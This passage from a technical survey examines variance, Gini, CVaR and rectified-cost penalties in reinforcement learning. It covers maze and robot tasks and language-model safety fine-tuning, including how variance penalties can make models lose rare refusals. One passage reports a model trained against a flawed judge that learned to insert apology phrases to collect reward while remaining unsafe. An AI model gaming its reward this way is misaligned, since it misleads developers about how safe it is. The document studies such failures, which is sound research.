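With λ = 1, the value used for the direct method, raising p makes the objective worse until p is almost 50%. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore learns never to succeed, just as a model that rarely refuses can learn to stop refusing altogether. The trap disappears only if λ is at most 1/130, far below the values of 0.6 to 1.2 that Luo and colleagues tried for this method. But the direct method escaped nearly the same trap when the goal reward was 20, so noise may well have contributed to the failure.

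The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the direct method and Luo and colleagues' method collected 50 episodes before each update, while the other two methods that penalize the return's variance updated after every episode.

### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two independent episodes, the two measures are

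Gini deviation = ½ · E[|G₁ − G₂|] and variance = ½ · E[(G₁ − G₂)²].

The Gini deviation doesn't square the differences between returns, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change its size relative to the average return. The same is true of the standard deviation. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm sorts the returns in a batch and weights each episode using the gaps between neighboring returns.

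The Gini deviation also makes the trap much smaller. In the two-outcome example, it equals 130p(1 − p), so raising p makes the objective worse only if λ is above 1 and p is below 1/2 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1.2, which Luo and colleagues used in the maze, the trap affects only agents that succeed less than about 8% of the time, whatever the size of the goal reward. Their method learned the safe route with both goal rewards.

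The Gini deviation is not monotone by itself. In the rare-refusal example, it is zero for the model that never refuses and 0.18 for the one that sometimes does. No measure of pure spread can be monotone, because all constant scores have the same spread. But the average harm plus λ times the Gini deviation never ranks a dominated policy first if λ is at most 1. In the same example, the ranking is wrong only when λ is above 1.11, whereas with the variance it is wrong when λ is above 0.56.

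The Gini method also did well on simulated robots. In LunarLander, a spacecraft gets 100 points for landing, and Luo and colleagues added random rewards with a standard deviation of 90 for landing on the right half of the ground. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy, though Xie and colleagues' method learned to land partway through training before losing the ability. The Gini method earned about as much as ordinary training and landed on the left more often.

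In three tasks with a simulated pendulum, a two-legged runner and a swimmer, the risk came from a region where rewards were noisy. Agents trained with the Gini method got more reward and spent less time in that region than agents trained with penalties on the variance of the return. Agents trained with the per-step method also learned to avoid the region in all three tasks. When the noise instead faded as the runner or swimmer moved forward, only agents trained with the Gini method clearly learned to move forward.

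### Nine measures of spread

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of spread in a similar maze and three of the robot tasks. The maze used four kinds of noise: normal, uniform, heavy-tailed (Pareto), and noise with a few extreme outliers.

Variance and semivariance, which counts only returns below the average, did worst. Both were hard to tune in the maze, and neither produced a reasonable policy in the pendulum and runner tasks. They also had by far the noisiest gradient estimates in the maze with normal noise. This is more direct evidence for noise as a cause than the 2023 experiments gave. It also suggests that subtracting the average before squaring isn't enough to solve the problem, since the semivariance estimate already does that.

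The other seven measures did better:

| Measure | Maze | LunarLander: safe landings | Pendulum | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR deviation | Safe route, learned fastest | Over 80% | Avoids noise | Avoids noise well, highest return |
| Gini deviation | Safe route | Over 80% | Avoids noise, slightly slower | Avoids noise well |
| Mean deviation | Safe route | Over 80% | Avoids noise | Some improvement |
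| Semideviation | Safe route | Over 80% | Avoids noise | Some improvement |
| Standard deviation | Weaker with uniform or Pareto noise | Below 60% | Inconsistent | Some improvement |
| Interquantile range | Weaker with uniform noise or outliers | Below the top four | Avoids noise, but slower | Avoids noise best |
| Mean–median deviation | Weaker with uniform noise or outliers | Below 60% | No clear avoidance | Some improvement |

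The CVaR deviation is the average return minus the average of the worst returns. The mean deviation and the mean–median deviation are the average distances from the mean and from the median, and the interquantile range is the gap between a high and a low percentile. The semideviation is the square root of the semivariance, and we can see from its success how much the square root helps. It divides the gradient by twice the semideviation, which keeps the steps smaller when returns are widely spread.

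In the runner task, penalizing any of the seven measures of spread produced higher returns than ordinary training, so these penalties don't always reduce performance. But Luo and colleagues designed these tasks to make risk avoidance easy to see. They could not do this in some other robot tasks, where similar noise made even ordinary training fail.

### Variance penalties that worked

Some methods that penalize variance directly have succeeded. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, train two value models alongside the policy. One predicts the average return after an action, and the other predicts the variance of that return. The second learns from surprises, meaning the gaps between the first model's successive predictions, once it has taken the rewards into account. If σ is the variance after an action and δ the surprise at the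 next step, then

σ = E[δ² + γ² · σ_next],

where γ is the discount on later rewards. A large goal reward that the agent is certain to receive causes no surprise once the first model has learned to expect it. The method therefore avoids the noise from squaring the whole return.

In a maze of four rooms, the goal gave a reward of 50 and a patch of squares gave random rewards that averaged zero. An agent trained with a variance penalty avoided the patch. Its average return was about the same as that of an agent without the penalty, because the detour only delayed the goal reward, and its returns varied much less. Very high penalty weights reduced exploration and made performance worse.

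In standard robot tasks, the penalty cost more. The comparison is with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Task | Average return, PPO | Average return with penalty | Change in average | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1557 | 1373 | −12% | −93% |
| Hopper | 1944 | 1624 | −16% | −39% |
| Walker2d | 3058 | 2625 | −14% | −24% |

An older method that computes the variance from squared returns kept the average return within 3% of PPO's. It halved the variance in HalfCheetah but barely changed it in the other two environments.

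Jain and colleagues penalize each action for the variance of the return that follows it, leaving out the variance that comes from choosing among actions. A rare action with a certain outcome therefore gets no penalty, however much better it is than the usual ones. This removes the bias against rare good outcomes, but only because the method doesn't penalize the full variance of the return.

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the second value model in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*. One version of their method penalizes actions whose estimated value has fluctuated a lot during training. In a 12 × 12 maze with a noisy region, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowered the variance of the return from about 3,000 to 500, with little change in the average return. They also ran Jain and colleagues' method in this maze, with a weight of 0.002. The reward for reaching the goal was 50, so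 the weight times the reward was 0.1, far below the level at which the two-outcome trap appears.

Panda and colleagues then simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 sensor measurements. The agent adjusts a heater to keep the critical current, the most the wire can carry without resistance, high and steady. They added noise that grows near the limits of the heater's range.

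| Penalty weight | Average current (A) | Average return | Standard deviation of return | Average of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

At a weight of 0.01, the standard deviation fell by 63% and the average current by 6%. No weight below 1 gave both a higher current and a smaller spread than a weight of 1, and the worst returns were highest at 1, so the figures don't support Panda and colleagues' conclusion that a weight of 1 makes both the current and the spread worse. A larger penalty can still increase the spread, which rose from 2.52 to 4.16 in their results. The stand-in can also fail at small weights. A second version, which measures disagreement among ten copies of the value estimates,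 raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55 at a weight of 0.01.

### What carries over to language models

A language model's reply usually gets one harm score at the end, so its per-step score and total score are the same. The per-step problem then arises only if the developer takes the variance over tokens. Suppose a 100-token reply scores 0 on every token except the last, which scores −6. The variance over its tokens is about 0.36, the same as if the last token had scored +6. The problem is more likely in long tasks where a judge scores every step.

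Group-based training already subtracts the group's average score, which removes the noise that a large constant score would add. Rare replies with extreme scores can still dominate the squared term, as the problems with semivariance suggest.

The two-outcome trap applies most directly to language models because it doesn't require several steps. Refusing corresponds to reaching the goal, and the calculation is the same for a model that usually complies with harmful requests. But unlike an untrained agent in a maze, a language model starts with some useful behavior, so it may already refuse often enough to avoid the trap.

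The success of Jain and colleagues' method is harder to transfer to language models. If a whole reply counts as one action and the judge always gives the same reply the same score, no variance remains after the action, so the method only minimizes average harm. If each token counts as an action, the method penalizes openings that could still lead to very different scores, but not openings that make a refusal certain.

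The noise in the mazes also comes from the environment, and an agent can avoid it only by taking another route. In a language model's single reply, most of the variation comes from the model's own sampling, and the model can remove that variation by always refusing or always complying.

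## Fine-tuning experiments that add a variance term to a language model's objective

No published fine-tuning experiment appears to penalize the variance of harm scores across several replies to the same prompt. The loss of rare refusals in language models is therefore still a prediction, supported by algebra and maze experiments. A developer could test it directly and fairly simply by training copies of a model that only occasionally refuses certain harmful requests, giving each copy a different penalty weight, and checking whether the refusals become more common or disappear.

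The most closely related experiments penalize other kinds of variance: in harm scores pooled over many prompts, in average scores across wordings of one request, in scores across criteria for one reply, or in scores from different reward models. Only the pooled variance includes variance among replies to the same prompt.

### Harm scores pooled over many prompts

The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of a variance penalty. It keeps the average harm score plus K standard deviations under a limit. Each of four GPUs stores its 256 most recent harm scores, so the mean and standard deviation come from about a thousand replies to many different prompts.

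K comes from a formula for confidence intervals, but Chittepu and colleagues multiply the formula's two parts by 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well. At their batch sizes, K is about 0.5 if a batch covers all four GPUs and about 1 if it covers only one. A plain confidence bound for their 4,000 test prompts would need a K of only 0.02, so the term is large enough to penalize spread substantially.

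The algorithm samples two replies to each prompt and compares them. If their harm scores are c₁ and c₂, and the pooled mean and standard deviation are m and s, their effective costs differ by

(c₁ − c₂) · [1 + K · ((c₁ + c₂)/2 − m)/s].

The objective favors the safer reply unless the square bracket is negative, which happens only if the midpoint of the two scores is more than s/K below the pooled mean. When K is 0.5, that is two standard deviations. Suppose K is 0.5, the pooled mean is −6, the standard deviation is 5, and the model answers a dangerous request with a harmful reply scoring 4 or a refusal scoring −8. The midpoint is −2, so the bracket is 1.4 and the penalty strengthens the preference for the refusal. The preference reverses mainly on prompts where both replies are already very safe.

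Chittepu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with the high-confidence method and compared them with models trained by Safe RLHF. Between 97% and 99% of the high-confidence models' replies scored as safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts. For Llama3.2-3B, it rated the high-confidence model's reply less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. These comparisons show no sign that the penalty made replies evasive.

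The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing spread, because the extra term also forces the average down. If the standard deviation is 8 and K is 0.5, keeping the average plus K times the standard deviation below zero requires an average below −4. Safe RLHF with a limit of −4 might have done just as well. The same problem affects a test with stricter limits, in which Safe RLHF missed limits of −9 and −12 and the high-confidence method met them, with one training run for each. Later work by Chittepu and colleagues, which constrains dominance instead, again uses Safe RLHF as the main baseline, so the separate effect of the spread term remains unclear.

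The method also checks each trained model on separate prompts and rejects it if the average harm might be over the limit, so its guarantee covers only the average. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned a version whose average harm was too high.

### Average scores across wordings of a request

Wang and colleagues tested V-REx, a penalty that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. In one of that paper's experiments, a classifier had to recognize handwritten digits whose color predicted the label better than their shape did. The link between color and label was stronger in one training set than in another, so a classifier that used color made fewer errors on the set with the stronger link. Penalizing the variance of the average error across training sets made the classifier use shape instead.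 It could then classify test images in which the link between color and label was reversed.

Worse performance on the easier training set was worth accepting in that experiment, because the low error came from a shortcut. The V-REx paper also warns that the penalty does not distinguish a poorly learned task from one with noisy data, and so can force "equally bad predictions everywhere".

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, applied the idea to RLHF. Their method sorts training examples into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, then trains the language model to raise the overall average and shrink the difference. They report more stable training and better generalization than with ordinary PPO. But the method also loosens the KL penalty on the harder examples, so the variance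 term may not account for all of the improvement.

V-REx did much worse in Wang and colleagues' safety training. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO and with GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the old and new policies over whole replies instead of token by token. Each task came in several versions. Some, called anchors, used formats that a simple rule could check, such as multiple choice. The others were open-ended, often with the request wrapped in a jailbreak, and a language model judged the replies. V-REx penalized the variance in average score across these versions.

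The table shows results on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. "All versions" is the share of tasks in which the model handled every version correctly.

| Training | Safety, single prompts | Safety, all versions | Moral reasoning, all versions | Math, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.92% | 71.15% | 34.31% | 64.60% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.15% | 35.40% | 7.15% | 60.71% |
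| GRPO with fixed anchors | 98.46% | 84.62% | 59.85% | 63.72% |
| GSPO | 97.02% | 70.19% | 40.15% | 65.49% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 85.80% | 33.20% | 10.80% | 58.94% |
| GSPO with fixed anchors | 99.81% | 98.08% | 65.69% | 68.14% |

V-REx, a penalty meant to make the model more consistent, halved the share of safety tasks the model handled consistently. The V-REx models were still safer than Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct without this training, which scored 60.96% on single prompts and handled no safety task correctly in all its versions. V-REx therefore canceled only part of the benefit of training.

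#### When the better version gets worse

Wang and colleagues say the result occurred because the variance also falls when the better version, usually the anchor, gets worse. They suggest that math suffered less because most of its versions have checkable answers, so the scores differ less in reliability.

However, the full objective also includes the average, which favors improvement on both versions. Let R_a be the risk on the anchor, meaning the average reward with its sign reversed, and R_o the risk on one open-ended version. With two versions, the objective is

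½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4) · (R_o − R_a)².

Its slope with respect to R_a is

½ − (λ/2) · (R_o − R_a),

which is negative only if the gap R_o − R_a is larger than 1/λ. With a smaller gap, the penalty weakens the incentive to improve on the anchor but doesn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues derive the same threshold in an appendix. It is also the turning point from the single-reply calculations, because the anchor lies half the gap below the average of the two versions, and half the gap exceeds 1/(2λ) when the whole gap exceeds 1/λ.

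Even a larger gap doesn't guarantee that the anchor gets worse, because both versions share the model's parameters. If the gap is 2/λ and the gradients of the two risks are equally long, the anchor still improves when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is above 1/3. In that case, training on the open-ended version improves the anchor more than the direct push worsens it.

It isn't clear whether the reward gap in the experiment was ever large enough for the penalty to reverse the incentive. Rewards ranged from −2 to 3.75, so the gap could be at most 5.75, and λ would have to be at least 0.17. Wang and colleagues don't report the weight they used for V-REx. Their own method used 0.0008, which is far below 0.17, but a weight in training code can act like a much larger one. For example, if the penalty sums log-probabilities over a reply's tokens and GRPO averages over them, a weight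 of 0.0008 acts like 0.24 on a 300-token reply.

The reported results also don't include separate accuracy on the anchors, so they don't show directly that the better versions got worse. A penalty that only made training noisier could have lowered the scores too. The results don't include repeated runs either, but chance is an unlikely explanation because safety and moral reasoning showed large drops with both algorithms.

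The V-REx figure of 35.40% for safety tasks handled correctly in all versions is also odd, because it would be 36.8 tasks out of 104. Every other row fits a whole number of tasks. The V-REx rows may be averages over several runs or come from a different test set. V-REx still lowered accuracy on safety prompts built by a different procedure from the training prompts, where the figures do fit whole numbers. Accuracy fell from 73.04% to 62.25% with GRPO and from 70.59% to 67.16% with GSPO.

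#### Holding the anchor fixed

Wang and colleagues' alternative, Anchor Invariance Regularization, holds the anchor's score fixed in the penalty. On the safety tasks built by a different procedure, it raised the share of tasks that the GRPO model handled correctly in every version from 13.73% to 60.78%.

Another experiment tested the method with a deliberately bad judge, which rewarded open-ended replies for containing phrases such as "I am sorry". A model trained with plain GRPO learned to use the phrases but was still unsafe by a more rigorous judge's scores. A model trained with fixed anchors got the same easy rewards but also behaved more safely. This suggests that reliable scores on one version of a task can make up for unreliable scores on another.

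The method protects the anchor, but it can still make an open-ended version worse. In the two-version form, the objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + λ · (R_o − R_a)², with R_a held constant in the second term.

The slope with respect to R_o is ½ + 2λ(R_o − R_a). If the open-ended version does better than the anchor by more than 1/(4λ), the slope is negative and training pushes the open-ended score back toward the anchor's. Wang and colleagues intend this, because they regard unusually good open-ended scores as a sign that the model is exploiting the judge. But if the model really does behave better on the open-ended version, training makes that behavior worse. A developer who trusts the judge could penalize only max(R_o − R_a, 0)², which never discourages improvement on the open-ended version.

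A variance penalty across wordings can also improve a reward model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that score a recorded trajectory against a written instruction. Rephrasing the instruction often changes the score. Penalizing the variance across paraphrases while training Qwen3-VL-4B made its scores more consistent and more accurate for all three types of paraphrase tested.

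The difference probably arises because all paraphrases of an instruction have the same correct score, whereas harm has no correct intermediate value. A reward model can score paraphrases too high or too low, so pulling its predictions together often makes them more accurate, but pulling a safe reply toward a harmful one only makes it worse.

### Scores on different criteria for one reply

Montero and colleagues, at Apple, provide the best comparison between an explicit variance penalty and a monotone alternative, although they penalize variance across criteria for the same reply. They start from GDPO (Group Decoupled Policy Optimization), which standardizes each criterion's scores within a group of replies. Z_j is the number of standard deviations by which a reply's score on criterion j exceeds the group average. GDPO averages Z_j over the M criteria, and this average, μ, determines whether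 training makes the reply more or less probable.

The explicit penalty replaces the average with

μ − βσ²,

where σ² is the variance of the standardized scores across criteria, and β is now the weight on that variance rather than on the KL penalty. The other version, SoftMin, uses

−(1/k) · log[(1/M) · Σ exp(−kZ_j)].

This is the entropic measure with its signs reversed. When the scores on different criteria are close together, it nearly equals the explicit penalty with β = k/2.

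The two formulas differ when a reply does especially well on one criterion. A small increase in Z_j changes the explicit score at a rate of

(1/M) · [1 − 2β(Z_j − μ)].

The rate is negative if Z_j is more than 1/(2β) above μ, so improving further on that criterion lowers the objective. For SoftMin, the rate is exp(−kZ_j) divided by its sum over all criteria, which is always positive. Montero and colleagues used β = 1 for medical questions, so the limit was 0.5 above μ. Under GDPO, the standard deviation across criteria was about 0.6, so a criterion less than one standard deviation above the mean could already be past the limit.

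The explicit penalty can even give a higher score to a reply that is worse on one criterion and equal on all others. Suppose there are ten criteria and 16 replies, and only one reply meets a certain yes-or-no criterion, such as warning about a dangerous drug interaction. Its standardized score on that criterion is 3.87, and the other replies get −0.26. If this reply and one of the others are both exactly average on the remaining nine criteria, then with β = 1 the reply with the warning gets −0.96 and the one without it gets −0.03. SoftMin with k = 2 gives them 0.05 and −0.03, which is the right order. The explicit penalty gets the order wrong for any criterion that a quarter or fewer of the replies meet. As with rare refusals, the better result counts against the reply because it is unusual.

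#### Results on medical questions

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply met the question's 5 to 17 criteria. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with their own scoring criteria. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five training runs, for the best checkpoint of each run and for the end of training.

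| Model size | Checkpoint | GDPO | Explicit penalty | SoftMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Best | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.172 ± 0.009 | 0.180 ± 0.005 |
| 3B | Final | 0.111 ± 0.036 | 0.023 ± 0.025 | 0.154 ± 0.020 |
| 7B | Best | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.215 ± 0.007 | 0.214 ± 0.010 |
| 7B | Final | 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.160 ± 0.035 | 0.152 ± 0.040 |
| 14B | Best | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.222 ± 0.018 | 0.254 ± 0.017 |
| 14B | Final | 0.042 ± 0.084 | 0.153 ± 0.080 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

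An earlier summary by Montero and colleagues gives slightly higher scores at 14B, 0.261 for SoftMin and 0.215 for GDPO.

At 3B, the explicit penalty clearly did worse than SoftMin by the end of training, by about nine standard errors. At 7B, there is no real difference. At 14B, SoftMin's final lead is 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance with five runs, but its lead at the best checkpoint is 2.9 standard errors.

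The explicit penalty can discourage improvement, but something else must cause scores to fall late in training. The 3B model collapsed after almost matching SoftMin at its best checkpoint, so the penalty didn't prevent it from learning. GDPO, which has no variance term, also collapsed at 7B and 14B, where the explicit penalty prevented most of the decline. A variance penalty can therefore reduce this decline even though it sometimes rewards the wrong change.

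The choice of β may explain part of the pattern. Montero and colleagues chose β and the schedule for k at 7B and used the same values for the other sizes. The explicit penalty matched SoftMin at 7B but had lower average scores at the other two sizes. It may be more sensitive to its weight, which would fit with the limit at 1/(2β). Performance rose and fell irregularly across the values of β they tried at 7B, but they ran each value only once, and single runs can be very misleading here. For example, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204 in a single run, and raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000.

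The results therefore favor SoftMin as the safer default, but they don't show how much damage the explicit penalty's wrong incentives did. Montero and colleagues could test this by counting how often the penalty ranks a reply below another that is no better on any criterion. In addition, the scores measure the quality of medical answers, so they provide little evidence about rare harmful replies.

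In a second task, the models learned to call software tools, with one score for a correct call and another for the right format. With two criteria, the explicit penalty discourages improvement on the higher-scoring one when the gap between their scores exceeds 1/β, the same rule as for two wordings of a request. Both penalties improved formatting faster than GDPO, but no method had a clear advantage in final accuracy. At 3B, the explicit penalty reached 81.4%, compared with 80.4% for SoftMin and 80.7% for GDPO. At 1.5B, it reached 71.3%, and the other two both reached 71.9%.

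#### When one judge is unreliable

Giving more weight to a reply's weakest criterion can backfire if the judge scored that criterion low by mistake. To test this, Montero and colleagues corrupted the scores for one criterion while training 3B models. When they flipped each of its yes-or-no scores with probability 50%, its weight under SoftMin rose from 1.01 to 1.19 times an equal share. Under a version that uses only the worst criterion, the weight rose much more, from 0.92 to 2.10. HealthBench scores changed by no more than 0.008 under any form of corruption.

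The test didn't include the explicit penalty. Relative to an equal share, the penalty gives a criterion a weight of 1 − 2β(Z_j − μ). The standardized scores average zero, so this weight averages exactly 1 over the group. Noise therefore can't increase a criterion's average weight, but it can still make the weight large or negative in individual replies.

The corruption was also random, which makes it relatively harmless. A judge that consistently scored polite refusals as unhelpful would be a different problem, because the model could learn to avoid such refusals. Montero and colleagues note that their tests don't cover judges whose errors depend on a feature of the reply.

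### Disagreement among reward models

A variance penalty can also target doubt about the score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they often gave the same reply quite different scores. Their method maximizes the average of

r̂ − σ² · log(π/π_ref),

where r̂ is the reward models' average score for a reply and σ² is the variance of their scores. This is the usual KL penalty with σ² in place of the fixed weight. The language model can change its behavior easily where the reward models agree, and stays closer to its original behavior where they don't.

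How often the language model gives a reply has no effect on σ². If all ten reward models agree that a refusal is harmless, the method doesn't discourage it, however rare it is. It also adds no extra penalty for a rare dangerous reply if the reward models agree on how bad it is. The method avoids the problem with rare refusals, but it isn't a substitute for penalizing inconsistent behavior.

Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 using ten reward models. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, using another language model to give each text a range of scores for its aesthetic value, with a wider range where people would disagree more. For each combination of language model and scorer, they did 80 training runs with the new method and 80 with ordinary PPO. The average reward was about the same, but its variance across the 80 trained models was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new method.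 This variance is between training runs, so it doesn't show whether a single model's replies became more consistent.

Banerjee and colleagues also report that their method was less likely to produce a model that scored worse than the original. As they expected, the benefit shrank when σ² was similar for all replies, because σ² then provides little information about which scores are unreliable.

Part of the benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty overall. If the scorer gives a range 20 points wide, the formula Banerjee and colleagues use makes σ² equal to 20²/12, or about 33, while the corresponding weight in ordinary PPO, as they describe it, is 1. Models that have to stay much closer to the same starting point will differ less from one another. Banerjee and colleagues made σ² more uniform by narrowing the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which probably also made σ² much smaller. Ordinary PPO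 runs with an equally strong average KL penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing which scores are uncertain.

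## Fine-tuning experiments that target the worst replies instead

A developer who worries about rare harmful replies can train against those replies directly and ignore how much the safe ones vary. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how they define the worst replies. They can target the worst replies in a batch, the worst replies to one prompt, every reply with a harm score over a fixed limit, or the upper end of the harm distribution compared with an earlier model's.

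### Training on the worst replies in a batch

In Chaudhary and colleagues' CVaR fine-tuning, the model writes one reply to each prompt in a batch. The algorithm then updates the model only on the fraction α of replies with the lowest rewards, using PPO and the usual KL penalty.

Training on only the worst replies from the start can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose each reply is scored as either harmful or harmless, the model complies with 80% of harmful requests, and training uses only the worst 40% of replies (α = 0.4). Those replies are then all harmful, so the model sees no better ones. To avoid this, Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and they use the whole batch for the first training steps before shrinking it at a steady rate to the fraction α. In the example, ordinary training on the full batch could bring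 compliance below 40%, and the worst 40% would then include some refusals.

The experiments tested the method on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue a movie review in a positive tone, or an online comment or web text without toxicity, and a classifier scored the result. The table gives the average reward on the most negative or toxic prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Higher rewards are better.

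| Task | Ordinary RLHF | CVaR fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Online comments | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The improvement is clear for the two toxicity tasks and less certain for movie reviews. CVaR fine-tuning also beat prompting, supervised fine-tuning and two earlier methods for steering text, DExperts and Quark. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the reward on hard movie prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11. All these figures describe the typical reply to a hard prompt, so they are little help in judging how bad the worst replies to typical prompts are.

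Chaudhary and colleagues report that focusing on the worst replies produced a higher average reward across all prompts than ordinary RLHF did. Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward on 5,000 movie prompts from 1.57 to 1.76. The advantage over ordinary RLHF is surprising, because ordinary RLHF maximizes the average directly and should score higher on it if both methods train to convergence with the same KL penalty. Either the ordinary runs stopped short of their optimum, or the CVaR models moved further from the starting model.

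The fluency results fit the second explanation. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to a fixed piece of ordinary text, rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with CVaR fine-tuning. It also rose from 46.3 to 48.6 when α was lowered from 0.4 to 0.2. The variety of words hardly changed. The tasks only involve continuing a text, so they don't test whether the model refuses harmless requests.

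### One model for several risk levels

When the worst replies are selected across a whole batch, they can all come from a few hard prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Replies to the first have a harm score of 0 in 80% of cases and 4 in the rest, while replies to the second score 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest. The worst 20% of all replies are 5s and 6s from the second prompt, which leaves out the 4s from the first. Selecting the worst 20% for each prompt separately would include them.

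Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the tail prompt by prompt. They also give the model α as an input, so that a user can choose the level of caution after training. The objective is

maximize E_α E_x[CVaR_α(G)],

where G is the reward minus the KL penalty, and CVaR_α is now the average of G over the lowest fraction α of replies to prompt x. They describe the method of Chaudhary and colleagues as if it had the same per-prompt form, although its algorithm ranks replies across the batch.

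A handful of replies per prompt is too few to locate the worst 10%, so Liu and colleagues train a small network to predict the threshold η from the prompt and α. Training lowers η when more than a fraction α of replies fall below it and raises η when fewer do. The policy update treats all replies above η alike and penalizes those below it by 1/α for each point of shortfall. A refusal above η is therefore never penalized, however rare it is.

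The model has five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and another small network mixes them according to α. This adds about 1% more parameters. Describing α in the prompt instead worked less well. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The next table gives results at values of α not used in training, on a task where the only aim was to lower the harm score. The scores are negated, so higher is safer. For the trained models, the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.2.

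| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Batch CVaR, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Batch CVaR, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Batch CVaR, separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matches four separately trained ones, but so does the model trained only at α = 0.1, which is within 0.1 of the best result at every level. On this task there is little reason to choose any setting but the strictest. The movie task showed a trade-off. On the worst 80% of replies, the model trained at 0.1 averaged 0.79 and the one trained at 0.9 averaged 0.89, although the runs varied a lot.

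The rows also show that a model can be consistent without being safe. Without fine-tuning, the averages for the worst 20% and the worst 80% differ by only 0.45, compared with 3.17 for the model trained at α = 0.9. A large enough penalty on spread would probably rank the original model first, even though it is much more harmful at all four levels. Training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 reduces the difference to 0.66 by improving the worst replies.

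Low harm scores don't mean that the replies are useful, because a small model that only has to avoid harm could write bland or irrelevant text every time. The main results include no helpfulness scores for this task and no test of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to compare replies for safety. It rated the separately trained models' replies safer slightly more often, in 52.5% to 56.4% of cases, so the near tie does not depend on the original scoring model.

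Unlike the variance weight λ, α has no unit. Multiplying every harm score by ten leaves the same replies in the worst 10%, although the developer still has to adjust the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues say choosing α for a given use remains an open problem and recommend that developers limit the range users can select.

### Counting only harm above a limit

Peng and colleagues' rectified policy optimization uses a fixed limit instead of a worst fraction. Safe RLHF's constraint on the average, E[C] ≤ 0, becomes

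E[max(C, 0)] ≤ 0.

A reply scoring −6 now counts as 0, the same as one scoring −1, so it can't offset a reply scoring +9. Applied to the three policies from the first example of the mean-variance objective, this gives:

| Harm scores, equally likely | Average | Average of max(C, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −6, −6, +9 | −1 | 3 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −11, +4, +4 | −1 | 2.67 |

The rare refusal in the last row lowers the rectified average, which would rise to 4 if the model replaced the refusal with another reply scoring +4. The same replacement would lower the variance-penalized average when λ is large enough, because it would remove all the variance.

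The order of averaging and setting negative scores to zero matters. If a developer averages the scores for each prompt first and then sets negative averages to zero, a prompt whose replies score −6, −6 and +9 averages −1 and counts as 0. Easy prompts can no longer offset hard ones, but low-scoring replies can still offset a high-scoring reply to the same prompt. Setting each reply's negative score to zero before averaging prevents both kinds of offsetting.

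Rectification is closely related to CVaR, whose formula contains E[max(C − z, 0)] with a z that depends on the model's own replies. Rectification fixes z at 0, so the objective is an ordinary expected cost and has no time-consistency problem. But the result depends heavily on where the cost model sets zero. A reply that scores −0.1 by mistake gets no penalty, and the objective doesn't reward making replies safer once they are under the limit.

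The constraint is also impossible to meet exactly, since a language model normally gives every possible reply a nonzero probability. A Lagrange multiplier that rises whenever the constraint fails would keep rising, so a developer has to cap it or allow a small amount of excess harm.

### Constraining the whole distribution

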